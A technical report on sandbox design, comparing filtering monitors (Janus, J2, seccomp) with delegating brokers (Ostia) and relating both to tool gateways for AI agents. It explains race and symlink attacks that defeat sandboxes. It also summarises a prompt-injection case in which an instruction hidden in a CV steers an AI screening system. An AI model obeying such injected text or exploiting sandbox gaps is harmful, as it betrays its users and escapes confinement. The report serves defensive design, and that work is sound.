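# Filtering and delegating sandboxes, from Ostia to AI agent tool gateways

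## Two ways to confine a program you do not trust

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted software. It limits which files, network connections and other programs the software can reach, because the software may be malicious or may contain a bug that lets an attacker take it over. In a *filtering* sandbox, a checker allows or denies each sensitive request the program makes, and the program carries out the allowed ones itself. In a *delegating* sandbox, the program has no direct access to files or the network, and a trusted process performs the permitted operations for it. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum drew this contrast in *Ostia* (2004), a paper about the sandbox of that name they built at Stanford University.

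Filtering was the dominant design at the time. The paper attributes filtering's worst security problems to the architecture itself, which would mean that more careful programming could only patch them one by one. People who build AI agents, which are language models that act on files and online services through other software, now face a similar choice. Some software must sit between the model and those files and services, and it can either approve the model's requests or execute them itself.

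### The kernel, system calls and file descriptors

An operating system shares one computer among many programs. Its central part, the kernel, controls the hardware, and each running program is a *process* with its own memory. *xv6* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2025), a textbook built around a small teaching system modelled on Unix, explains that this separation depends on the processor's privilege levels. The kernel runs at a level that permits privileged instructions, such as those that determine which memory a process can access. Ordinary programs run at a lower level, where they can do little more than compute on their own data. If one of them attempts a privileged instruction, the processor jumps to kernel code, which can terminate the program.

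A program that needs a file must therefore make a *system call*, a request to the kernel for an operation such as opening a file or starting another process. The processor raises the privilege level, runs a prearranged function in the kernel and returns to the program with the result. The teaching system has 20 system calls, and production kernels have many more.

To read report.txt, a program first makes the system call `open` with the file's name. The kernel looks up the name and returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that stands for the opened file. The program then uses this number instead of the name when it calls `read` or `write`. By convention a process starts with descriptors 0, 1 and 2 for its input, output and error messages, so the first file it opens usually gets number 3. The number is an index into a table that the kernel keeps separately for each process, so a program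 gains nothing by guessing the numbers in another process's table.

One process can also pass a descriptor to another. According to Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)*, the Linux manual page on local communication between processes, this passes a reference to the open file, and the descriptor will probably have a different number in the receiving process. The receiver can then use the file even if it never had permission to open it.

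### Why confine a document viewer

"Privilege" can also mean the rights of a user account. Unix decides whether a process may open a file by checking the account the process runs under. Designers made these checks for machines shared by many people. According to the lecture notes in MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), the checks stop an untrusted process from corrupting other users' data but not the data of the user who runs it.

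That is too little protection for a program that reads files from strangers. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) addressed web browsers that passed downloaded documents to separate viewers. One such viewer, ghostscript, displayed files written in PostScript, a full programming language. Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of C, and its older versions let a malicious document start processes and read or write the user's files. An attacker who takes over such a program through a bug gets every privilege of the user's account, even though the user only looked at a document.

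Goldberg and colleagues built Janus, a sandbox, because rewriting every viewer in a simple and secure form would have been far too much work. Janus applies the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its legitimate work requires. It checks system calls, since a process can do little harm outside its own memory without making one. A hijacked viewer can still scramble its own memory, which is acceptable. Putting the checks in a library inside the viewer would not work, because an attacker who controls the viewer can overwrite the library.

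### One file, two routes

Suppose a user opens a downloaded document, report.txt, in a sandboxed viewer. The sandbox's policy, a file of rules, lets the viewer read report.txt but none of the user's other documents.

In a filtering sandbox, the viewer calls `open("report.txt")` as usual. A tracing mechanism in the kernel pauses the viewer and sends the details of the call to the *monitor*, a separate trusted process. The monitor checks the request against the policy and returns "allow". The mechanism then resumes the viewer and lets its call proceed, and the kernel opens the file and returns descriptor 3 to the viewer. If the monitor returns "deny" instead, the call fails immediately with an error code.

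In a delegating sandbox, the same call cannot succeed on its own, because the kernel part of the sandbox blocks every call that gives direct access to files or the network, whatever the arguments. Code loaded into the viewer turns the attempted call into a message and sends it to a trusted process outside. This process also compares the request with the policy, but if the policy allows it, the process opens report.txt itself. It receives a descriptor, perhaps number 7 in its own table, and passes it to the viewer, where it becomes number 3. If the policy forbids the request, the trusted process does not open the file and the viewer receives an error code.

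Garfinkel and colleagues call the trusted process in the delegating design the "agent". In this report, that process is the *broker*, and "agent" always means an AI agent. "Monitor" has the same meaning as in the Ostia paper.

On both routes, once a request is permitted, the viewer holds a descriptor for report.txt and reads the file with its own `read` calls, which neither the monitor nor the broker inspects. Ostia doesn't intercept these calls because doing so would slow the program considerably without adding protection. The sandbox starts the program with almost no descriptors, so any it gains later must have been granted after a check.

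The two approaches differ in which program has the power to open files. A filtering sandbox leaves this power with the viewer but suspends each attempt to open a file until the monitor allows or denies it. If the monitor allows it, the viewer opens the file and the kernel returns a descriptor directly to the viewer. A delegating sandbox gives this power to the broker instead. The broker opens the file and gives the viewer access to that file only. For operations that yield no descriptor, such as renaming a file, the viewer receives only a success or error code.

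Later systems extend delegation in different ways. gVisor, for example, intercepts a program's system calls and handles them in its own reimplementation of Linux, so no call passes directly to the host kernel.

### Trusted code, races and confused deputies

The *trusted computing base* is all the code that must be correct for the protection to hold. In the report.txt example, it includes the kernel and either the monitor or the broker. It excludes everything in the viewer, including the code that forwards requests to the broker, because a sandbox must hold even when an attacker has rewritten all of the viewer's memory.

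A *check-to-use race* is a flaw in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. The name report.txt is an entry in a directory, and another process may be able to change that entry. For example, the monitor might look up report.txt, find a harmless document and allow the call. Before the kernel carries out the call, a cooperating process replaces the entry with a symbolic link, which redirects to another file, in this case the user's private key. The kernel follows the link and opens the key. Garfinkel and colleagues regard such races as a fundamental property of filtering, because the sandbox checks the call while the operating system separately grants access.

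A delegating sandbox can still open the wrong file if its broker checks a name and the name is then changed to refer to a different file before the broker opens it. But because the broker makes the `open` call itself, its programmers can choose a way of opening files that prevents this. The programmers of a monitor cannot, because the untrusted program makes the call.

A *confused deputy* is a program that is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in the compiler's home directory, which held its file of usage statistics and also the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to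 that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for each file. He does not blame the user's request or the compiler's code, which was correct when it was written. His remedy is the *capability*, a token that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. If the user hands over a capability for the output file instead of a name, the compiler cannot confuse the user's authority over that file with the company's. A file descriptor works in much the same way. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* apply the remedy to Unix by having a launcher with limited authority open the debug file and pass the descriptor to the compiler.

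A broker is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds access that the viewer lacks and acts on names the viewer supplies, so any gap in its policy check becomes an action performed with the broker's authority. A monitor's wrong answer also does harm, but the call it allows still runs with the viewer's own rights. Delegation thus lets designers avoid the race, but it makes the trusted process a deputy that must be hard to trick into misusing its access.

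### AI agents and their tool calls

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model itself only produces output. Ordinary software around it, the *harness*, does the rest. In the description that the software company Modular gives in its handbook, the harness keeps the state of the conversation, offers tools to the model, executes approved actions and decides whether to prompt the model again or stop. The model's structured request for an action is a *tool call*, which names an operation and its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools, sets out a format for such calls. With a tool named `read_file`, and without some metadata that the protocol requires, a request for the familiar file would look like this:

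```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "report.txt" }
  }
}
```

The harness sends this message to a server, which runs the tool and returns the text of the file for the model to read. A *tool gateway* is a service between the agent and its tools that checks tool calls and may also carry them out. A gateway that only approves calls, leaving the harness to make them with its own passwords and keys, resembles a monitor, while one that holds the keys and makes the calls itself resembles a broker.

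An agent needs confining for much the same reason as ghostscript does, since both process material that an adversary may have written. With a language model, the adversary does not need a programming error to exploit. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications, and an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. Current models enforce no boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt, so the model may follow the hidden instruction. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. His main recommendation is to use ordinary, predictable software to constrain what the system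 can do, which is an application of the principle of least privilege.

Some products already move access away from where an agent's code runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older arrangement in which the agent and the code it executes sit next to the user's credentials. In the company's newer service, the harness runs separately from the sandbox, and the sandbox cannot reach the credentials. This looks much like Ostia, where only the broker, not the viewer, can open files.

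The likeness between Ostia's broker and a tool gateway is incomplete. A broker can answer a request for report.txt with a descriptor, a capability that the viewer can then use without further checks. The tool call above returns text, which goes straight into a model and can steer it. Some tools return an identifier for later use, such as the number of a shopping basket. For servers that authenticate their callers, the protocol's specification says that this identifier is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. Ostia's design could also assume that the program sending requests was hostile, whereas a gateway receives requests from an agent that is usually doing what its user asked. Does a gateway that runs tool calls itself gain what Ostia gained?

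## How a filtering sandbox works and where it fails

J2 (Janus version 2) grew out of repeated rewrites of Janus, a sandbox for document viewers. Garfinkel and colleagues worked on J2 before they built Ostia, and they use it as their standard example of filtering. J2's monitor runs as an ordinary process, and a kernel module called mod_janus intercepts system calls. The original Janus relied on existing Unix tracing interfaces, but these were a poor basis for security, so J2's programmers wrote their own.

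### One call through J2

To open report.txt in a sandboxed viewer, the monitor first starts a child process, which closes all the descriptors it inherited. The monitor attaches itself to the child through mod_janus, and the child then loads the viewer. From that point J2 handles every sensitive call in the same way:

1. The viewer calls `open("report.txt")` and the processor enters the kernel. A hook at the entry point hands control to mod_janus.
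2. The module copies the file name from the viewer's memory into a buffer in the kernel. It then resolves the name to a full path, following any symbolic links.
3. The module puts the viewer to sleep and notifies the monitor. Only the monitor's answer can wake the viewer.
4. The monitor reads the type of call and the copied arguments, compares them with the policy and answers "allow" or "deny".
5. After "allow", the kernel carries out the call, using the module's copy of the name. After "deny", the viewer receives an error code.

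If the viewer starts another process, the module holds the new process until the monitor has attached to it as well.

J2 resolves file names inside the kernel because an earlier version did so in the monitor and got it wrong. Garfinkel explains in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) that the same name can refer to different files for two processes, because each process has its own working directory and may have its own root directory. The kernel's function for resolving names, run on the viewer's behalf, gives the right answer, and using it removed several hundred lines from the monitor. Janus had a similar problem with network connections. It kept its own record of which protocol each descriptor used, but the programmers had overlooked a call that duplicates descriptors, so the record could be wrong. The programmers knew Unix well and other people had read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake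 until a rewrite several years later.

Denying a call can also do harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up when they are no longer needed. If a sandbox refuses the call that gives up the rights, and the program does not check for an error, it keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services and advises sandbox builders to allow such calls or stop the program.

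### The gap between check and use

Even a monitor with accurate information is vulnerable to check-to-use races, because it decides at step 4 and the kernel acts at step 5. The viewer is suspended between those steps, but other processes can still run and change what the monitor checked.

Filtering is difficult because a system call does not carry enough information for the monitor to decide whether to allow it, according to MIT's lecture notes. The monitor cannot tell whether descriptor 5 is harmless without checking the process's descriptor table, or whether the path `a/b/c` is harmless without checking what `a` and `a/b` currently are. To carry out the call, the kernel looks up the same information again, which may have changed since the monitor checked.

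Garfinkel and colleagues sort this changeable state by what shares it: the threads of one process, several processes with shared memory, or every process on the system.

### State shared between threads

A process can run several *threads*, which execute at the same time and share the process's memory, working directory and descriptor table. While one thread waits for the monitor, the others keep running. Suppose the monitor checks a call on descriptor 7 and finds that it refers to a type of network connection the policy permits. Another thread can make descriptor 7 refer to a different connection before the kernel acts. Copying the argument does not prevent this, because the number stays the same and only the connection it refers to changes.

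J2 has no fix for this, so it blocks multithreaded programs from running. That was tolerable in 2003, when relatively few Linux applications used threads, but today it would exclude web browsers and much server software. Garfinkel suggested that a kernel module could lock the shared state during a check, but he had not built this and did not know how much it would slow programs down.

### Memory shared between processes

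A program passes a number to the kernel in a register, a small store inside the processor, and the kernel copies the registers as soon as the call begins. A file name does not fit in a register, so the program passes the address where the name begins, and the kernel normally reads the text only when it needs it. If the name is in memory shared with another process, that process can change it after the monitor has read it but before the kernel does.

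J2 closes this gap with the copy at step 2. The monitor and the kernel both use the text in the kernel buffer, which no untrusted process can change. The copying code makes up about 25% of mod_janus, which adds complexity in the most sensitive part of the system. The module also has to let system calls take their arguments from kernel memory, so a mistake in how it handles addresses could expose that memory to the untrusted program. Earlier versions of Janus put the copy in a read-only region of the program's own memory. That needed less kernel code, but the monitor had to guard every call that could change the region's permissions.

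### The file system

All processes share the file system, and J2 solves only part of the problem this creates. The kernel resolves a relative path such as `../report.txt` from the working directory, which another process can move between the check and the use. J2 avoids this by giving the kernel the full path.

Symbolic links defeated it. A full path contains no links when the module resolves it, but any part of the path can become a link immediately afterwards. Resolving the path again doesn't help, because it can change again after that. Garfinkel and colleagues knew of no filtering sandbox that had solved this problem.

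Garfinkel describes several attempts to solve this problem. One banned creating links to protected files, but it did not cover links that already existed or that other programs had made. Another banned creating or renaming any link, but the program could still rename the directories that contained them. In a third, the monitor added a flag to each `open` call so that the call would fail on a link, but the flag applied only to the last part of the path. Linux has since added `openat2`, a call that can refuse links anywhere in the path. A program that used it for every file would be much easier to filter, but a sandbox cannot count on an untrusted program to do so. A monitor that rewrites the program's calls to add such protections is doing more than filtering.

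### Are the races practical to exploit?

An attacker can exploit the gap between check and use even though it lasts only a tiny fraction of a second. Watson tested this in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) on three systems that add security checks around system calls. In one of them, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, the checks run inside the kernel, and the gap was often between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 millionths of a second on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. Another system, Systrace, consults a separate process, as J2 does, and its gap was over 100,000 cycles. Watson's attacks succeeded every time, and the shorter gap did not make them measurably harder, so speeding up the monitor does not prevent them.

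Of the toolkit's 23 wrappers for Unix, 16 had at least one vulnerability. Some only kept logs or looked for intrusions, and there the race let a program put false information in the record. Moving a check into the kernel is not enough by itself, because these wrappers read a file name from the program's memory and then the kernel's own code read it again.

Watson distinguishes between changing an argument's literal value and changing what that value refers to. Copying prevents only the first, which is why J2 had mixed results. It protected the text of a file name but not what the name referred to. Several wrappers had no flaw because they based their decisions on the system call number or on the kernel's own record of the process's rights, which the program could not alter during the call.

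### When filtering is sound

These exceptions suggest that a separate check is safe when its decision depends only on values that cannot change before the kernel uses them. *Seccomp*, a Linux facility for filtering system calls, is designed to meet this condition. A process loads a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at the start of each call. The filter receives the call's number and its arguments as plain numbers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter cannot follow an address into the process's memory, so it is not vulnerable to check-to-use races.

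Such a filter can block `open` completely. It can also limit `socket`, which creates an endpoint for a network connection, to certain kinds of connection, because a number specifies the kind. But it can't let a program open report.txt while refusing the user's private key, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name. The documentation warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents seccomp as a tool for building sandboxes. Sandbox builders can still misuse it, because some processors support several ways of making system calls, each with its own numbering, and a filter that doesn't check which one the program is using may block the wrong call. Seccomp can also forward a call to another process for a decision, but the documentation warns that this is open to the old race.

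A filter can safely rely on a numeric argument only if its decision depends on the number itself. A file descriptor such as 7 doesn't meet this condition, because the number refers to an entry in a table that other threads can change.

The kernel can also close the gap by checking the object when it resolves the name. Landlock, another Linux facility, lets any process restrict its own access to files. Its rules apply to kernel objects, not to the arguments of system calls (Salaün, *Landlock LSM*, 2026). For a file, that object is the *inode*, the kernel's record of the file, which exists independently of the file's names. When the viewer opens report.txt, the kernel follows the name to an inode and checks the rules for that inode before it returns a descriptor. If another process has replaced the name with a link to the private key, the kernel reaches the key's inode and refuses access. A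 replacement after the check has no effect because the kernel already holds the inode. The access rights stay attached to the descriptor, even if the viewer passes it to another process.

Landlock also only allows or denies operations, so the separation between J2's decision and the kernel's action is what makes J2 unsafe. Races are a fundamental property only of filters that decide separately from the operation, although Garfinkel and colleagues attribute them to filtering in general. Watson recommended building checks into the kernel for this reason, with locks that prevent the object from changing during the check, although he noted that programmers can still make mistakes with them. Linux, Windows and macOS all now support sandboxing in the kernel, partly to avoid the problems Garfinkel described, according to MIT's notes.

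Filtering inside the kernel is less flexible than filtering in a separate monitor process. A separate monitor can apply any policy its programmers can write, and they can change it without modifying the kernel. Landlock's design forbids its rules from communicating with programs outside the kernel, so an access decision cannot wait for a person's approval or a reply from another service.

### Missed calls and exposed monitors

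The monitor cannot block a request that never reaches it. Garfinkel lists several ways a program can affect files without opening them. For example, when a program crashes, the kernel may write its memory to a file. A process can also receive a file descriptor from another process that opened the file under a different policy.

Some tools also miss ordinary system calls. Waking a separate process for each call is slow, so newer tools place the interception code inside the program and replace its system call instructions with jumps to that code. Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues (2024), in *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, described their tool of this kind, lazypoline, as "fully exhaustive". Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025), in *Clair Obscur*, disputed this. Lazypoline and a similar tool, zpoline, start working only after their library has loaded, and by then even `ls`,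 the command that lists files, has made more than 100 system calls. The library may also fail to load in a new process, because it depends on a setting that the process might not inherit. The researchers discovered this when one of their test programs accidentally switched the interception off.

Their replacement, K23, combines three methods. A separate process traces the program from its first instruction until K23 has loaded its library. The library then replaces only the instructions that earlier trial runs identified as real system calls, because a tool that guesses can overwrite data that looks like a system call. A slower kernel mechanism catches every call the trial runs missed. On web servers and databases, K23 kept about 98% of normal performance, compared with 57% for the kernel mechanism alone. These tests measured only interception, with no policy to check, so a real sandbox would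 be slower.

K23 also assumes that something else protects its internal data from the program. The builders of the original Janus had rejected checks inside the viewer because they lacked such protection. *Secpoline* (Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues, 2026) tries to make checks inside the program's process safe with *memory protection keys*, a processor feature that divides a process's memory into groups and can quickly switch access to each group on or off. The program runs with access to the monitor's memory switched off.

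Any program can execute the instruction that changes the access settings, so Secpoline has to find each occurrence and stop the program from running it. The monitor also needs its own copies of standard libraries, because a hijacked program could influence the monitor through shared ones. A second, smaller monitor supervises the system calls that the first makes for its own purposes. Secpoline blocked all the known attacks that the researchers reproduced, and it slowed programs by between 1.88% when compressing the Linux source code and 25.86% when downloading a large file. The guarantee assumes that the monitor, the operating system and the hardware contain no exploitable bugs.

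Secpoline handles races much as J2 did, by copying untrusted data into protected memory before checking it. It also uses locks to keep the monitor's record of descriptors and memory consistent with the kernel's, which lets it support threads, which J2 did not allow. But locks inside one process cannot stop another process from changing a directory entry. Secpoline's monitor issues approved calls itself, so its programmers could choose a safe way to open files, but the monitor would then be doing part of a broker's job.

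## How Ostia performs operations for the confined program

Ostia has three parts: a small kernel module, an *emulation library* that runs inside the confined program, and a broker for each confined process. Garfinkel and colleagues built it for Linux, and it runs existing programs without modifying or recompiling them.

The kernel module, mod_ostia, prevents a fixed set of system calls from executing, including `open` and `socket`. The set is the same for every program because the module does not read the policy. A fixed list can go out of date. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, for example, and a module whose list lacked it would let a program use it to open files. When Ostia runs as root (the administrator's account), it also uses `chroot` to give each confined process an empty directory as the top of its file system, so that an `open` that got past the module would find no files.

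The emulation library lets ordinary programs work under these restrictions. When the program makes a blocked call, the module transfers control to a routine in the library, the *handler*, which turns the call into a message to the broker. The handler must be in place before the program runs its first instruction, because even loading the program's shared libraries requires opening files. Ostia therefore starts its own loader, which contains the library. The loader registers the handler with the module, maps the program into memory and jumps to its start. An earlier sandbox by the same researchers redirected calls by replacing the program's shared libraries, so delegation doesn't depend on this mechanism.

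### An open call, step by step

Suppose the user is called Ana and the document viewer's policy file contains the line `path-allow read /home/ana/report.txt`. The viewer's working directory is `/home/ana`.

1. The viewer calls `open("report.txt")`. The module finds `open` on its list and passes control to the handler instead of executing the call.
2. The handler puts the operation and its arguments into a message and sends it to the broker over a *Unix domain socket*, a channel between processes on one machine. It also examines the machine instruction that made the call. If the instruction has the expected form, the handler overwrites it with a jump to itself, so later calls from the same place skip the detour through the module.
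3. The broker reads the message into its own memory, works out which file the name refers to and compares that file with the policy.
4. The policy allows reading, so the broker opens the file itself. The kernel returns a descriptor, say number 7.
5. The broker replies with the result and attaches the descriptor. The kernel adds an entry for the open file to the viewer's table, as number 3.
6. The handler returns 3 to the code that called `open`.

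The kernel has to do the transfer at step 5 because the number 7 identifies the open file only in the broker's table. According to Arch Linux's manual page, the effect is the same as duplicating the descriptor into the other process's table. The new entry refers to the open file and no longer depends on its name. For example, if a program holds a descriptor for `/tmp/foo.jpg` and someone replaces that name with a link to the system's password file, the descriptor still refers to the picture (Orlitzky, 2020).

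### Which calls go to the broker

Ostia delegates any call that refers to a file or a network host by name. A call that only uses a descriptor the program already holds goes straight to the kernel. This works because Unix separates naming a file from using it.

| Kind of call | Examples | How Ostia handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains a new descriptor | `open`, `socket` | The broker makes the call and passes the descriptor back |
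| Acts on a name without returning a descriptor | `rename`, `chmod`, `mkdir`, `sendto` | The broker makes the call and returns the result code |
| Changes the properties of an open file or socket | `bind`, `ioctl` | The program passes its descriptor to the broker, which makes the change |
| Uses, copies or closes a descriptor | `read`, `write`, `fstat`, `dup2`, `close` | The program makes the call itself |
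| Sends a signal to a process | `kill` | The broker sends it, but only to processes in the same sandbox |
| Reads or changes harmless process state | `getpid`, `gettimeofday`, `signal` | The program makes the call itself |

`socket` fits the rule about names only loosely, because its arguments specify a type of connection rather than a name, but it gives the program a new descriptor. Ostia refuses some other calls outright.

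Calls such as `bind` need special treatment because they act on a descriptor the program already holds but change what the program can do with it. `bind` attaches a socket to a local address, such as port 80 for a web server. A policy might allow this for TCP sockets but not for UDP sockets. If a filtering sandbox ran multithreaded programs, its monitor could approve `bind` for a TCP socket, and another thread could then make the same descriptor refer to a UDP socket before the kernel ran the call. In Ostia, the program sends the descriptor to the broker, which then has its own reference to the socket. The broker queries the kernel for the socket's type, checks the policy and binds the socket. If another thread changes what the program's descriptor refers to, it alters only the program's own descriptor table, so the broker still binds the socket it checked.

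Ostia also controls `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`, because processes can use them to pass descriptors to each other. It makes an exception for the socket between a program and its broker, which the program must use directly because it has no other way to send the broker a request.

### The state a broker keeps

The name `report.txt` identifies a file only relative to a working directory, so the broker keeps a record of the viewer's. When the viewer calls `chdir` to change directory, the broker updates this record and reports success. It does the same for the viewer's user and group identities and its *file-creation mask*, which specifies the permissions to withhold from files a process creates. Before handling a request, the broker sets its own directory, mask and identities to match the viewer's, so that the operation has the same result as it would outside the sandbox.

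Taking on the identity also keeps the kernel's ordinary permission checks in force. If Ana's account has no right to read a file, the broker's `open` fails even if the sandbox policy allows it, so the broker does not have to work out for itself what Ana may read. Fedora's *File System Manipulation*, a guide for programmers, advises against reimplementing these checks outside the kernel because they are complex and races are hard to avoid. Other researchers had warned that switching identities was itself error-prone, but Garfinkel and colleagues did not find it difficult, and they took much of the code directly from the Linux kernel.

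The confined process runs without privilege. When a program that expects to start as root calls `setuid` to give up its rights, the broker changes its record of the program's identity and the call succeeds. If the call were refused, a carelessly written program would continue with full rights. Running the process without privilege also limits the damage if a program escapes the sandbox, since it has no administrator rights to misuse.

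One lesson Garfinkel drew from Janus was to avoid keeping copies of the kernel's state, because the monitor's copy could differ from the state the kernel used to carry out a call. Ostia's record-keeping appears to conflict with this lesson, but an Ostia broker uses the same record to check a file and to open it. An error in the record can make the program misbehave, but it does not by itself cause the broker to check one file and open another.

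The emulation is still a weak point. *TxBox* (Jana, Porter and Shmatikov, 2011), a paper on a different kind of sandbox, accepts that Ostia and a similar system called Plash solve the race problem, but argues that emulating the Unix interface is inherently difficult and leaves delegating sandboxes prone to subtle security bugs. It cites two bugs, both in Plash, and only one was a security hole. The other made `open` return an error when a program used a particular option. This is weak evidence about Ostia, but the general concern is reasonable because a broker must reproduce many details that a monitor can leave to the kernel.

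TxBox avoids emulation by running the program inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The kernel holds back the program's changes to the system until a monitor has inspected them, and discards them all if they violate the policy. This approach requires more kernel modifications than delegation does.

### Starting programs, copying processes and using threads

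`execve` replaces the program running in a process with another one. Because the call names a file, Ostia's rule is that the broker should perform it, but the broker would then replace itself. Ostia's kernel module therefore adds a call named `fexecve`, which takes a descriptor instead of a name. The broker can check and open the program file, and the confined process can then execute it. The emulation library makes sure every new program starts through Ostia's loader, so that the handler is in place again. POSIX, the standard for Unix interfaces, adopted a function also named `fexecve` in 2008. According to Courier's *fexecve*, a copy of the Linux manual page, the function is meant to let a program verify an executable's contents before running it.

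`fork` creates a copy of the calling process, and the copy needs its own broker. The library notifies the existing broker, which forks a second broker and returns a socket connected to it. The library then asks the kernel to fork the program. The parent and child both hold both sockets after the fork, and each closes the one it does not need.

Threads are harder because they can share a working directory and a file-creation mask. When they do, a `chdir` or `umask` call by one thread also affects the other, according to Debian's copy of the manual page for `clone`, the Linux call that creates threads. In Ostia each thread has its own broker, so a change that one broker records must reach all of them. Between requests, each broker checks for a change made by another broker and updates its own directory if it finds one. If the brokers were instead threads with a common working directory, they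 would have to take turns, because a broker changes its own directory while it checks a path, and this would slow the program down.

This arrangement removes a race that J2 could avoid only by refusing to run multithreaded programs. Suppose a filtering sandbox did run one. A thread whose working directory is `/tmp` tries to open a file called `shadow`, and the monitor approves. A second thread then changes the shared directory to `/etc`, so the kernel opens `/etc/shadow`, which holds the system's encrypted passwords. An Ostia broker adopts a new directory only between requests, so it checks and opens the file in the same directory. That directory may be `/tmp` or `/etc`, depending on which thread was faster.

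J2 uses one monitor for all its processes, but a single shared broker could deadlock correct programs. Suppose one confined process, the producer, sends data over a socket to another, the consumer. If the consumer's request comes first, the broker calls `recvmsg` on its behalf and waits for data. The broker cannot handle the producer's request to send until `recvmsg` returns, and `recvmsg` cannot return until the producer has sent something, so both programs wait forever. J2's monitor doesn't have this problem, because it only approves the call and the consumer does the waiting. Garfinkel and colleagues do not regard having a broker for each process as a burden, since a broker that manages the state of one process is simpler to write.

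### How the broker opens a file safely

Delegation by itself eliminates several of the races that threaten filtering sandboxes. J2 had to copy file names into the kernel so that no other process could alter them after the check. In Ostia, the broker receives the name in a message, so later changes to the original don't affect the broker's copy. For sensitive calls, the broker also uses its own descriptor table and working directory, which the program can't access.

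The file system is different because every process shares it. Garfinkel and colleagues say that a delegating sandbox that "naively opened files" would be as vulnerable as any carelessly written program. If its broker checked `/home/ana/report.txt` and then passed the same name to `open`, another process could replace the file with a link to Ana's private key between the two steps. Even a second confined process could do this if the policy allows changes in that directory, by asking its own broker to make the replacement while the first broker is still at work.

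A careful broker opens one part of the path at a time. With today's Linux calls, and leaving out error handling, this looks as follows:

```c
int root = open("/", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int home = openat(root, "home", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY | O_NOFOLLOW);
int ana  = openat(home, "ana",  O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY | O_NOFOLLOW);
int file = openat(ana,  "report.txt", O_RDONLY | O_NOFOLLOW);
```

`openat` looks up a name inside a directory that the program already holds as a descriptor. `O_NOFOLLOW` makes the call fail if the last part of the path is a symbolic link. This flag was not enough for J2, but here each call receives a single name, so there are no earlier parts of the path to attack. If an attacker replaces `ana` with a link before the third line runs, that line fails. Replacing it afterwards has no effect, because the broker already holds the real directory and looks for `report.txt`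 there. Orlitzky calls the process "safe by induction" because each step begins in a directory that the program reached safely, and no link can redirect the step itself.

This code refuses every symbolic link, including the many legitimate ones. Garfinkel's 2003 paper on Janus outlined a procedure that follows them. When the next part of the path is a link, the program reads the link's target with `readlink`, inserts the target into the path and continues from there, one part at a time. It stops when it reaches a file or finds that the path violates the policy. If an attacker changes the link after the program has read it, the program still follows the text it read and checks that text against the policy.

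Paths that contain `..`, the parent directory, need further care because another process may have moved the current directory, and `..` would then lead somewhere else. Fedora's guide tells programmers to keep each parent directory's descriptor open while they work further down. A broker that does this can return to the directory it came from without looking up `..` again.

Linux had no `openat` in 2004, so Garfinkel's procedure used the working directory instead. The program moves into each directory in turn and looks up the next name from there. Fedora's guide warns that this is safe only in a single-threaded process, since another thread could change the working directory partway through. An Ostia broker meets this condition because it is a separate process with its own working directory.

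Modern Linux can do much of this work in one call, `openat2`. Its lookup options are mainly meant to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths (Linux man-pages, *openat2(2)*), which is what a broker needs to do. One option refuses all symbolic links. Another, `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, makes the call fail if the lookup leaves a chosen directory at any point. If the path contains `..` and the kernel cannot rule out that a race led outside the directory, the call returns an error and the broker can try again. These options are hard to implement correctly, even inside a kernel. FreeBSD's first version of `RESOLVE_BENEATH` had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement.

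Careful lookup doesn't protect against *hard links*. A hard link is an additional name for the same file, so there is no redirection for the broker to refuse. If the policy lets a program write anywhere in `/home/ana/work`, and that directory contains a hard link to a file that has a protected name elsewhere, the broker will open the file for writing. A broker can refuse to create such links, because the request names both paths, but other programs may already have made some. According to Fedora's guide, there is no known way to avoid changing hard-linked files when an untrusted user owns the directory.

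According to the same guide, opening a file can rewind a tape drive, and the call sometimes blocks indefinitely. A broker should therefore check the policy before it opens anything, even though checking the open file would be easier. Another advantage of separate brokers is that a blocked `open` delays only the process that requested it.

### Why the emulation library needs no trust

An attacker who takes over the viewer can rewrite the emulation library, but the library contains no security checks and has no access of its own. If the attacker removes it and calls `open` directly, the kernel module still blocks the call. If the attacker uses it to send false messages, those messages are only requests, and the broker checks them like any others.

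This makes interception much easier than it is for tools such as lazypoline and K23, where a missed system call goes unchecked. If Ostia's library fails to redirect a call on the module's list of blocked calls, the call fails and the program may stop working, but it gains no access. The list itself must be complete.

The library can simplify the trusted code by taking over some of its work. For example, it can replace `truncate`, which shortens a file given by name, with calls to `open`, `ftruncate` (which shortens a file given by descriptor), and `close`. The broker already handles `open`, so it needs no code for `truncate`. The library also packs the arguments of each call into a message. The broker still has to check the message's format, and this code must be reliable because a hostile program can send any bytes.

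### Returning something other than what the program asked for

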